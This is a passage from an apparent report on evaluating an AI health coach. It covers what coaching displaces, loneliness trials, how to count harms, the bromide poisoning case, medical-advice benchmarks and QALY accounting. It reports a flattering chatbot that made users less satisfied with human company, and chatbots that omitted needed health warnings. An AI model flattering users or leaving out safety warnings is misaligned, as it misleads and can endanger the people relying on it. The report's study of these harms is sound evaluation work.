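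| Human company | A good answer instead of a friend's bad diet advice | A recipe from the coach instead of a quick text to a cousin | An evening with a chatbot instead of dinner with a friend |

Replacing a poor source of advice is a benefit, and sometimes the coach replaces nothing. In the Pew survey, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of US adults use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Without a chatbot, some of them would probably not have asked anyone.

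### The displacement ratio

The displacement ratio is the share of a coached activity that replaced other activity of the same kind:

$$\text{displacement ratio} = 1 - \frac{\text{increase in total activity}}{\text{increase in coached activity}}$$

Suppose people who are offered a coach do 60 minutes of coached exercise a week, but their total exercise is only 35 minutes higher than the control group's. The other 25 minutes replaced exercise they would have done anyway, so the displacement ratio is 25/60, or 42%.

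The 42% offset rate covers exercise alone. If people also sat more between workouts, the offset rate for all movement would be higher, but the displacement ratio wouldn't change.

The ratio is only as precise as the estimate of total exercise. If the 95% interval for the 35-minute increase runs from 15 to 55 minutes, the ratio could be anywhere from 8% to 75%. The ratio can also be high when people change only what they record. Someone who starts logging their usual walk to work as a coached walk has a displacement ratio of 100% but hasn't lost any exercise.

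The value of a minute also depends on its intensity. Exercise guidelines generally count one minute of vigorous exercise as two minutes of moderate exercise. If the 60 coached minutes were brisk walking and the 25 lost minutes were hard swimming, the gain is 60 − 2 × 25 = 10 moderate minutes, instead of 35. If the lost minutes were gentle strolling worth half as much as brisk walking, the gain is 47.5.

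### Does AI advice replace medical visits?

Surveys suggest that AI advice leads some people to skip medical visits and others to make them. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that 14% of West Health-Gallup respondents who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days said it had led them to skip a visit. Many more used it alongside visits, 59% to do their own research before seeing a doctor and 56% to do so afterwards.

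EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* gives figures from eHealth, an online insurance marketplace. Among people who used AI for health, 37% said the advice led them not to get care and 30% said it led them to get it. If each decision involved one visit, 100 such people would make seven fewer visits in total, even though the advice changed 67 decisions. The total also doesn't show whether the skipped visits were needed or the extra ones were useful.

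These surveys ask people to guess what they would have done without AI, which they may not know. Counting who later saw a professional is no better. In a poll by the health policy group KFF (2026), 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice said they followed up with a clinician, compared with 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice. The rest of the mental health group didn't necessarily give up an appointment. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to use AI for mental health advice (30% against 14%), and many of these uninsured users might not have seen a professional anyway.

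When AI mostly replaces other ways of looking things up, it helps only if people end up with better answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a randomized study in which people used large language models to assess medical cases. They identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. People now use newer models, but the study also found that standard tests of medical knowledge did not predict how badly people would do with the models' help, so better test scores are weak evidence that newer models have solved the problem.

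### A chatbot before the appointment

The best evidence on medical care comes from a trial at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomized access to a medical chatbot among adults who had just booked an appointment online. They compared 5,828 visits by patients with access and 5,838 by patients without it, all to the same group of doctors.

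Patients with access to the chatbot were no less likely to turn up for a visit, but the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Total spending did not change. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access, so the effects among those who used it when given access (the complier effects) were much larger, with prescriptions falling by 27 points and tests rising by 16 points.

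The chatbot's advice showed the same tendency. It recommended tests without caution in 94.5% of the replies that discussed them, but attached cautions to most mentions of medication. Chen and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that protect AI developers from liability, since a developer is more likely to be blamed for a harmful drug than for an unnecessary test.

The chatbot therefore seems to have replaced some of the doctor's influence without replacing the visit. That may be a gain in China, where doctors often overprescribe, but some patients may have gone without drugs they needed. Patients with access to the chatbot also said they were less satisfied and less likely to follow the doctor's advice, although only 13% of patients answered the survey.

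Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but the difference was only marginally significant. They may have recovered faster, gone to another hospital, or stayed home when they should have come back.

The trial can't show whether a chatbot stops people from booking, because everyone in it had already booked. To measure that, an evaluator would have to randomize access among people not yet seeking care, then count all their visits.

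### Taking AI away from people who use it

AI may also replace company, even when people use it for practical tasks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 US ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

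Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (P = 0.03). This is a small effect, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. In-person contact rose by 0.18 standard deviations relative to the one-day group. Emotional state and time spent working did not differ significantly between the groups.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some people in the 14-day group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have asked AI. But only 7.7% of the written answers described this switch, and 42.3% reported little or no change in social life. A health coach could likewise replace some conversations with other people, such as asking a sister for recipes or a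 running partner about shoes.

Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the heaviest users of AI benefited most from giving it up, as they should have if each hour with AI replaced some time with people. However, people who had had their accounts for longer did benefit more. Perhaps the benefit depends on how settled the habit is, or perhaps people are bad at reporting how long they spend with ChatGPT each day.

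Dropout is another concern. By the end of the two weeks, 25.7% of the one-day group, who could earn a $5.71 bonus, had stopped answering, compared with 14.1% of the 14-day group, who could earn $80. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout using people's recorded traits.

Removing AI can show what established use is doing to people now, which a trial with new users cannot. But the effect of removing it may not be the reverse of the effect of introducing it, for several reasons:

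- People may need time to rebuild what they lost. If a coach replaced a weekly walk with a neighbor, the neighbor may have found another partner by the time the coach is gone. Two weeks without AI would then understate the company it had displaced.
- Sudden removal can force people to ask for help. Someone who has built a work routine around ChatGPT may need colleagues for two weeks in a way that they never did before they had it. This would overstate the displacement.
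- The people who take part may be unusual. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 users and accepted only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This probably excluded many of the people who valued it most.

Two weeks after the trial ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also reported using AI less, although usage data shared by some participants showed no significant difference. A short break may therefore have changed people's habits, in which case the trial measured the effect of an interruption as well as that of having no AI.

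### Adding AI conversations

A much larger French trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), added AI use instead of removing it. The researchers asked a random half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressed feelings and ate more dinners alone.

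Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that in the trial of 12,365 people, the AI group also spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet the group found the conversations pleasant, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the harm. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to AI may prolong brooding and make people slightly less inclined to go out or call someone.

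The effects may be small. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), describes a planned sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The trial also tested the effect of being asked to have a personal conversation every day, which is not how most people use a chatbot. Participants with little to discuss may have looked for a problem to talk about.

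Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, found the opposite for Flourish, an app built to improve well-being. They randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to use the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. Its chatbot, Sunnie, suggests activities such as journaling, nature walks and complimenting someone.

Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster with the app. Students with the app also reported more positive feelings and a stronger sense of belonging. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. The evidence for the benefits is fairly weak, because the app's significant effects on changes in outcomes over time had P values between 0.01 and 0.05. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and a third owns shares in it, although the people who ran recruitment and data collection had no such ties.

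### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

A chatbot could also make human company less satisfying without reducing how much of it people have. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) tested this in a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. Some participants discussed personal dilemmas with an AI that agreed with them, and others with a neutral AI or one that challenged them. A fourth group had no AI conversations. The topics included unhealthy ways of coping and neglecting sleep, which people might well raise with a health coach.

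People with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so a study that measured only that time would have shown no displacement.

The difference between 5.51 and 5.70 is the effect of flattery, so we can't use it to tell whether people with the neutral AI were better or worse off than people with no AI. A company that removes flattery may also lose users. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

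### Why the trials disagree

The French trial found harm and the Flourish trial found a benefit, but their comparison groups probably aren't the main reason, because neither trial gave its comparison group a new AI product. The French controls could keep using AI as usual, but that would normally shrink the measured harm, not create it. Flourish's waiting list is a bigger concern, because students who knew they had received a well-being app may have expected to feel better, and this expectation alone might explain such small effects.

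Comparison groups matter when researchers ask whether a chatbot can replace a person. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester university students each texted a chatbot, texted another student or kept a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but the students had no chance to support it in return.

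The timing of measurement matters too. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments in which people felt less lonely right after 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot, about as much as after talking to a person. Even if that relief is real, it could fade within days, or the chat could replace a phone call the person would otherwise have made.

The users also differed. The Flourish students were becoming less lonely anyway, and they lived among potential friends, so a suggestion to compliment someone was easy to follow. The French trial covered adults in general, many of whom presumably had family dinners they could miss. An isolated person may have little company for a chatbot to replace. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

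Product design is a plausible explanation, because Flourish directs people to others while the French participants could keep talking to the AI. The flattery trial gives this some support, because its chatbots all used the same model and covered the same topics, yet the way they responded changed how people felt about their social lives. But nobody has compared Flourish with an ordinary chatbot in the same population.

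An evaluator could randomize people to an ordinary chatbot, a version that encourages contact with others, or no new product. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used part of this approach by randomizing 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. Including both students and isolated older people would show whether the best design depends on the user.

### Finding what the coach replaced

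In a time diary, people record what they did during a day and who was with them. A week has 10,080 minutes, so any time the coach adds to one activity must come from another. Here is an invented breakdown of the 60 minutes of coached exercise.

| Main activity | Offered minus control, minutes a week |
|---|---|
| Coached exercise | +60 |
| Other exercise | −25 |
| Television and phone | −15 |
| Time with family and friends | −15 |
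| Sleep | −5 |
| Total | 0 |

A fitness tracker might record the exercise and the lost sleep, but it wouldn't show that 15 minutes came from time with family and friends. The diary should also record who was present during exercise, because someone who skips a badminton game loses company as well as exercise. Zhao and colleagues used a shorter method: 11 daily surveys that asked people how many others they had interacted with and how long they had spent socializing and working. An evaluator should add a question about how satisfying the company was, because the flattering AI affected that satisfaction but not the time spent socializing.

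Insurance claims can show whether the coach changed the number and type of medical visits. The evaluator should sort visits into groups before seeing the results. If, for every 1,000 people offered the coach, visits for colds fall by 30 and visits for chest pain rise by 20, the coach may have done a lot of good even though total visits fall by only 10. If visits for chest pain fall and emergency admissions for heart attacks rise, it may have done serious harm.

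Insurance claims miss care that people pay for out of pocket, and they can't show that someone asked the coach instead of a friend who is a nurse. Hospital records are more detailed but cover fewer places, so they would miss any care the patients in Sichuan may have received elsewhere. Sometimes a simple question about the total from all sources is enough. In the Illinois program, employees' answers suggested that its screenings did not merely replace ones at a clinic.

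Records from other services can show whether a new source of advice takes over their work. *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service* studied an online version of England's medical advice line that did not use modern chatbots. For every 1,000 online contacts, the number of calls that staff assessed by phone rose by 1.3% (95% interval −0.4% to 2.9%). The website therefore seems to have added to the phone service's work or left it unchanged. Because this was a before-and-after study, growing demand could have hidden some replacement. An evaluator who randomized access to an AI coach could compare calls from the two groups if participants agreed to let the phone service match its records to the trial.

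## Finding harms that averages and small trials miss

Apart from false reassurance and lost company, an AI coach can hurt people directly by giving bad advice or making them anxious about a number. Trials of health apps can easily miss such harms because researchers usually design the trials to detect benefits and often don't ask about harm.

### Six direct harms and how to count them

To count a harm, an evaluator needs a data source and a definition that two people would apply the same way. These are possible definitions of harms from an AI coach.

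| Harm | What to count | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Replies recommending something that clinicians judge likely to hurt this user | A random sample of real conversations |
| Omitted warning | Replies that lack a warning or referral clinicians consider necessary | The same conversations |
| Injury | Injuries that stop someone's usual activities for at least a day | A monthly question, plus insurance claims |
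| Disordered eating | People whose score rises past the cutoff on an eating-disorder questionnaire | The questionnaire, at the start and every three months |
| Anxiety about tracked numbers | People whose anxiety score worsens by a set amount | An anxiety questionnaire, plus an open question about tracking |
| Delayed treatment | People who wait more than a day to seek help for chest pain or another listed symptom | Interviews and clinic records |

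A coach can give wrong advice or omit a warning without hurting anyone. Injury, disordered eating, anxiety and delayed treatment also happen to people without a coach, so they count against the coach only if they are more common among people offered it. In the trial behind *Efficacy and safety of a digital therapeutic for alcohol dependence*, 32.9% of the app group and 33.6% of the control group had an adverse event, which is any harmful event during a trial, whatever its cause. One person in the app group ruptured a tendon, but a single case like that could easily be chance.

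The timing of an injury can also help identify its cause. *Validity, Accuracy, and Safety Assessment of an Aerobic Interval Training* describes app-based exercise for people awaiting major surgery. Of 75 participants, 29 had an adverse event, 12 of them during training, including five cases of pain and two of dizziness. Exercise is a likely cause of those 12, but the other 17 are harder to explain.

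A good trial design can hide a harm. *Effectiveness of mHealth Interventions Aimed at Promoting Physical Activity*, a review of programs for workers, lists rashes and itching from activity trackers among the most common adverse events. If both groups wear the same wristband, as they should for a fair measure of movement, both get rashes and the comparison shows no difference. When an AI coach comes with a wristband, evaluators have to count that harm separately.

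Tracking can cause distress too. *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health* describes people who became anxious about choosing the wrong answer when recording their symptoms, or felt guilty when they missed a day. A daily sleep score might have similar effects. *Early Life Intervention in Paediatrics Supported by E-Health (ELIPSE)*, the plan for two trials of a coaching app for parents, lists several such harms to record, including distress from self-observation, fixation on health, and stress when the coach's support ends.

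Disordered eating is especially easy to miss in a weight-loss trial, because someone who starts eating dangerously little will at first raise the average weight loss.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

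A man had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months replacing salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. He improved during three weeks in the hospital and was still well two weeks later.

The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. They think if ChatGPT suggested swapping chloride for bromide, it was probably for another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The fault may therefore have been a missing warning more than a false statement.

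The case is good evidence that a chatbot can contribute to a serious poisoning, but it can't show how often this happens. Calculating a rate requires the number of people poisoned and the number who asked similar questions, and a case report covers one person. Doctors also tend to publish unusual cases, so thousands of people could hurt their knees following a chatbot's advice without any of them appearing in a journal. Other people with bromide poisoning may never have had the right blood test. We also can't tell whether this man would have found bromide without ChatGPT, since he was already determined to avoid chloride. He probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, so the case is weak evidence about current models.

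The bromide case suggests that evaluators should ask participants an open question about what they have changed on the coach's advice, and investigate any unexplained hospital admission. Ordinary questionnaires don't cover bromide, and the man at first told doctors he wasn't taking anything.

Lawsuits against chatbot companies can also suggest harms to look for. But their claims are allegations, and they don't show how common those harms are either.

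### Potential harm in a model's answers

Tests of a coach's advice can cover far more cases than doctors will ever publish. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025, revised 2026) scored 20 large language models and four clinical tools on 100 medical cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers also made ten variants of each case, changing details that should not affect the answer.

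The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's MedGemma family. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, also lists GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) lists the clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, as AMBOSS LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health.

For each case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential). Recommending an action rated 3 or lower counted as an error of commission, and leaving out one rated 7 or higher counted as an error of omission. An error counted as potentially severe only if all three doctors rated it that way.

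The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. A reviewer who checked a coach's replies only for wrong recommendations could therefore miss most of the serious problems. By comparison, recommending nothing at all could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

*IatroBench* (2026) scored harm from omission and commission separately in six models, with higher scores meaning more harm. GPT-5.2 did slightly better than Claude Opus on commission (0.09 against 0.16) but worse on omission (1.13 against 0.79), so which model is safer depends on which harm the evaluator counts. An Opus model did the scoring, which may have biased the results toward Opus.

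Wu and colleagues point out that the NOHARM percentages aren't injury rates. The cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, while most people who use a coach ask easier questions in less precise language. The strict automated grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a patient's own doctor might provide anyway.

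### What people did with a chatbot's help

The Oxford trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* compared how well models performed alone with how well people performed when using them. It randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to work through written medical scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

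When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models did worse on both tasks, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants began with an incomplete description of the problem. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answers. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar messages, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

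Wu and colleagues ran a randomized study in which 101 doctors wrote plans for the NOHARM cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but doctors often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had made.

Replacing people with simulated users doesn't solve the problem. In the Oxford study, language models playing the patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, much more often than real people did. Their scores also barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

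The trial didn't measure injuries, because nobody in it was ill. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic. The data are also from August to October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details.

### From a bad answer to an injury

Several things have to happen before a bad answer hurts someone. A rough estimate of the number of people injured is

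$$\text{injuries caused} = U \times a \times b \times c \times h - \text{injuries that would have happened anyway}$$

Here $U$ is the number of users, $a$ is the share who ask a question where a bad answer could seriously hurt them, $b$ is the share of those who get a bad answer, $c$ is the share of those who follow it, and $h$ is the share of those who follow it who are hurt.

Suppose a coach has 100,000 users and 2% of them ask such a question. If 10% of those 2,000 people get a bad answer, half of those follow it, and one in ten of the people who follow it is hurt, 10 people are injured. If seven of them would have found equally bad advice through a web search and been hurt anyway, the coach caused three injuries.

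NOHARM provides some evidence about $b$, but only for doctors' questions. The Oxford trial tested how people turn answers into decisions, using imaginary illnesses. Neither estimates $a$ or $h$. For $c$, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 63 people who had used chatbots for health information. Thirty said they had followed the advice and 12 had checked it against another source. People may be less likely to follow advice that sounds dangerous, so this figure may not apply to bad answers.

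A randomized trial can compare injuries among people offered the coach and people not offered it, without relying on a chain of guesses. This works only if the researchers look for injuries and enroll enough people to detect a difference.

### How often app trials report harms

Many trials don't report harms. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found 171 trials of mental health apps, of which only 55 (32%) reported adverse events. For comparison, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of trials in six general medical journals in which 89% of reports mentioned adverse events, although 27% gave no information on severe ones.

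Studies of exercise programs have similar gaps. In the review of activity programs for workers, 9 of 17 studies gave no information on adverse events. *Safety of videoconferencing for physical rehabilitation and exercise* found that only 37% of trials defined what counted as an adverse event. *Invisible Harms, Visible Benefits?* reviewed 309 studies of physical activity for people with neurodevelopmental disorders, such as autism. Only 14 set out in advance how to monitor harm, and only one checked for harms that appeared after the program ended.

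A standard for reporting harms already exists. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, ask researchers to:

- define the harms they will measure, and say how and when they will measure them
- describe how they found any harms they hadn't planned to measure
- report how many people in each group they analyzed for harms, as well as for benefits
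- avoid calling a treatment "safe", because readers may take it to mean that there is no risk

An earlier version, published in 2004, had little effect. Across 522 trials, the share that reported each item ranged from 9% to 69%.

The standard distinguishes systematic collection, such as giving everyone the same questionnaire, from relying on people to volunteer problems. An evaluation of an AI coach needs both, because a questionnaire gives comparable counts and a volunteered complaint may reveal a problem nobody expected. *Using Postmarket Surveillance to Assess Safety-Related Events in a Digital Rehabilitation App* describes a search for adverse events in messages from users of a back-pain app. A coach's chat logs could be more informative than these messages, but the comparison group has no such logs. The evaluator should therefore ask both groups directly about problems, on the same schedule,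 and use the logs only to identify possible harms to investigate.

### What zero events among 300 people means

Suppose researchers ask everyone in a trial about injuries, and none of the 300 people offered a coach has had a serious one. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 people in a million.

This follows from the rule of three. If each person has a chance $p$ of being injured, the chance that none of $n$ people is injured is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no injuries is the one that makes this chance 5%:

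$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of the 300 people in a trial reports an injury, the upper 95% confidence limit on the injury rate is about 3/300, or 1%. If only 150 of them answered the injury question, the limit is about 2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms, and for how long, before interpreting a zero. A three-month trial can only detect injuries that occur within those three months.

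The rule applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. If 60 of the 300 people were over 75, the limit for that age group is 5%, even though nobody in the trial was hurt.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the total rate of a harm, including injuries that would have happened without the coach. To show that the coach causes a harm, a trial has to detect a difference between groups, which takes many more people. When a coach doubles the rate of a rare harm, the earlier sample-size formula simplifies to roughly $n \approx 23.5/p_0$ people per group, where $p_0$ is the rate without the coach. The table uses the full formula, with an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

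| Rate without the coach | People needed per group | Extra cases per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 200 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 100 |

A typical app trial might detect a doubling of sore muscles but has almost no chance of detecting a doubling of heart attacks. If a coach raises the rate of a harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, there is a 55% chance that none of the 300 coached people in a trial will experience it. But among a million users, the same increase would harm an extra 1,000 people.

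Evaluators can partly make up for a trial's small size by counting a more common event that precedes the rare harm. Many more people wait a day with chest pain and survive than die after ignoring it, so a trial could compare how long people in each group wait to seek care. Waiting time is a surrogate outcome, however, and longer waits may not lead to more deaths. Evaluators can also pool data from several trials if those trials used the same definition of the harm.

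### How a good average can hide a harmed minority

Even a common harm can disappear in an average. Suppose a coach raises well-being by 2 points for 90% of people and lowers it by 8 points for the other 10%. The average change is

$$0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 8 = +1 \text{ point}$$

A trial that reported only the average would call this a success, although one person in ten became much worse off.

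One remedy is to count how many people in each group get worse by enough to matter to a patient or doctor. The evaluator should choose this clinical threshold before seeing the results. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials*, the review of mental health apps, reports that 6.7% of people in app groups deteriorated, but that the odds of deterioration were, if anything, lower than in control groups (odds ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.62 to 1.01). The 6.7% comes from only 13 app groups, and trials that measure deterioration may differ from those that don't.

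A coach can harm some people even when the same share of people get worse with it as without it. If 8% get worse in both groups, the coach may have had no effect on anyone, or it may have prevented 4% of people from getting worse and made a different 4% worse. From the totals alone, the share of people the coach made worse could be anywhere from zero to 8%.

If the people harmed have something in common, a subgroup analysis can help find them by estimating the coach's effect separately for different kinds of people. For a walking coach, the evaluator might plan to look at people with an old knee injury, people with a history of eating disorders and people over 75, because there is reason to expect harm in each group. The trial has to include such people, but Junqueira and colleagues note that trials often exclude people with other illnesses, who may then get the product after its release.

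Subgroup analyses also need large samples. If a subgroup makes up a share $s$ of the trial, detecting a difference in effect between it and everyone else takes about $1/(s(1-s))$ times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. That is 4 times as many when the subgroup is half the sample and 11 times as many when it is a tenth. An evaluator who is worried about a small group should recruit extra people from it, because finding no significant harm among 30 people with a history of eating disorders is only weak evidence that the coach is safe for them.

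Searching through many subgroups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if there are no real differences. Ignoring every unplanned finding would also be a mistake, because the bromide case shows that harms can occur that nobody thought to list. An evaluator who finds an apparent harm among people with diabetes, for example, should report how many subgroups were searched and test the finding in new users. If the possible harm is serious and a warning has few drawbacks, the company can add the warning while that test is running.

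## Adding benefits and harms into one account

An AI coach may get people walking more but also lead a few to injure themselves and others to put off seeing a doctor. The net-effect formula gives each change a weight so that the evaluator can judge whether the good outweighs the bad. Before choosing weights, the evaluator has to decide what the account covers.

NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to provide, counts all health effects on patients and, when relevant, on their carers. It tracks these effects long enough to capture every important difference between the options. The table lists the choices for a hypothetical AI coach, and the account of its benefits and harms appears below.

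| Question | Choice for the invented coach | What another choice would change |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts? | 10,000 adults offered the coach | Adding their families would bring in lost dinners and shared walks |
| Over what period? | A year's use, with its effects on health for life | Stopping after a year would catch most injuries but miss most prevented disease |
| Compared with what? | No offer, but free use of other chatbots | A world without chatbots might make the coach look more useful |
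| In what units? | Quality-adjusted life years | Separate counts would avoid weights but give no total |
| How uncertain? | A 95% interval for the total | Separate intervals can't simply be subtracted |

This is a health account, so it leaves out any pleasure people get from taking extra risks.

### Quality-adjusted life years

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life in full health or the equivalent. NICE uses QALYs because they combine length and quality of life in one measure that works across different diseases. Researchers score a person's health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, often using a short questionnaire about things like pain, mobility and anxiety. They then multiply each score $q_j$ by the years $t_j$ the person spends at that level:

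$$\text{QALYs} = \sum_j q_j\, t_j$$

Two years at a health score of 0.8 equal 1.6 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). If a coach raises someone's score from 0.80 to 0.82 for six months, the gain is 0.01 QALYs, or nearly four days in full health. In the first worked example, the gain of 0.8 days of good health per person comes to about 22 QALYs for 10,000 people.

Researchers usually give future health less weight. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, a QALY gained in 20 years counts as about half a QALY today. Discounting therefore lowers the estimated net benefit of a coach that may cause a knee injury now but prevent a heart attack in 20 years.

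Critics often object that QALYs are unfair to disabled people. If a disability lowers someone's score to 0.7, saving a year of that person's life counts for less than saving a year of a healthy person's, even if both value the year equally. QALYs also treat one day gained by each of 365 people as equal to a year gained by one person. *A framework for organizing and selecting quantitative approaches for benefit-harm assessment* (Puhan, Singh and colleagues, 2012) adds that QALYs assign values to states of health, not to changes between them. A runner with a new injury may therefore get the same score as someone who adapted to that injury years ago.

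Germany's agency mostly uses separate clinical measures instead of QALYs, according to *Addressing methodological and ethical issues in practicing health economic evaluation in China*. But anyone who decides whether to offer a coach has to weigh its effects somehow, and QALYs at least make the weights visible.

### Measured and modeled gains

Measured QALYs can differ greatly from modeled QALYs. *Short-term and long-term cost-effectiveness of a pedometer-based exercise intervention* (Anokye, Fox-Rushby and colleagues, 2018) reports both for PACE-UP, a trial that randomized 1,023 inactive adults in London to usual care or a 12-week walking program with a pedometer, delivered by post or with a nurse's support.

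After a year, the postal group was walking 642 more steps a day than the control group, and the nurse group 677 more. But both had slightly fewer QALYs than the control group over that year, by 0.004 per person in the postal group (95% interval −0.017 to 0.009) and 0.007 in the nurse group (−0.020 to 0.007). Both intervals include zero, so neither QALY difference is clear.

Anokye and colleagues then modeled the rest of people's lives, using disease rates from long-term studies of active and inactive people. They estimated that the postal program would add 759 QALYs per 100,000 people (95% interval 400 to 1,247), or nearly three days of full health per person.

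The two results are compatible because walking prevents strokes and diabetes mainly in later years, and the trial's one-year interval ranges from the equivalent of a loss of 1,700 QALYs per 100,000 people to a gain of 900. But the modeled gain depends heavily on assumptions, falling from 759 to 211 QALYs if the protection lasts one year instead of ten.

About 150 of the 759 QALYs come from assuming that people feel better in the year they become active. The researchers estimated this benefit by comparing active participants with less active ones, adjusting for recorded traits, so selection bias may have inflated it. The randomized groups showed no such improvement. The model also left out adverse events.

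A model can produce a much larger estimate if it starts from people who chose to take part. *A Nationwide Physical Activity Intervention for 654,500 Adults in Singapore* (Ang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) estimated that running a national step challenge every year for a decade would add 78,800 QALYs. That is 0.12 QALYs per participant, about 16 times the PACE-UP estimate.

Ten years of cash vouchers may well do more than a 12-week program, and the model left out some possible benefits, such as less depression. But participants weren't randomly assigned to the challenge, and the 654,500 people were the estimated 38.5% of registrants who would keep syncing their trackers until the end. Ang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been more health-conscious than other people. Their interval of 55,700 to 102,000 QALYs doesn't account for the bias this would cause.

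### The rule against double counting

The harms an evaluator should subtract depend on how the benefit was estimated. If both randomized groups reported their health throughout the year, their QALYs already reflect any anxiety, injury or missed care that affected their health in that year. If the evaluator modeled the benefit from step counts, they still need to include every effect that step counts don't capture.

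| Effect of the coach | If QALYs were measured for a year | If QALYs were modeled from total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting more after a walk | Already included | Already included |
| Worry about a sleep score | Already included | Subtract it |
| Pain from a knee injury | Included for that year; subtract later pain | Subtract it, but not the lost steps |
| A late diagnosis that causes illness in year three | Subtract it | Subtract it |
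| Eating more after exercise | Subtract only its later effects | Depends on the studies behind the model |

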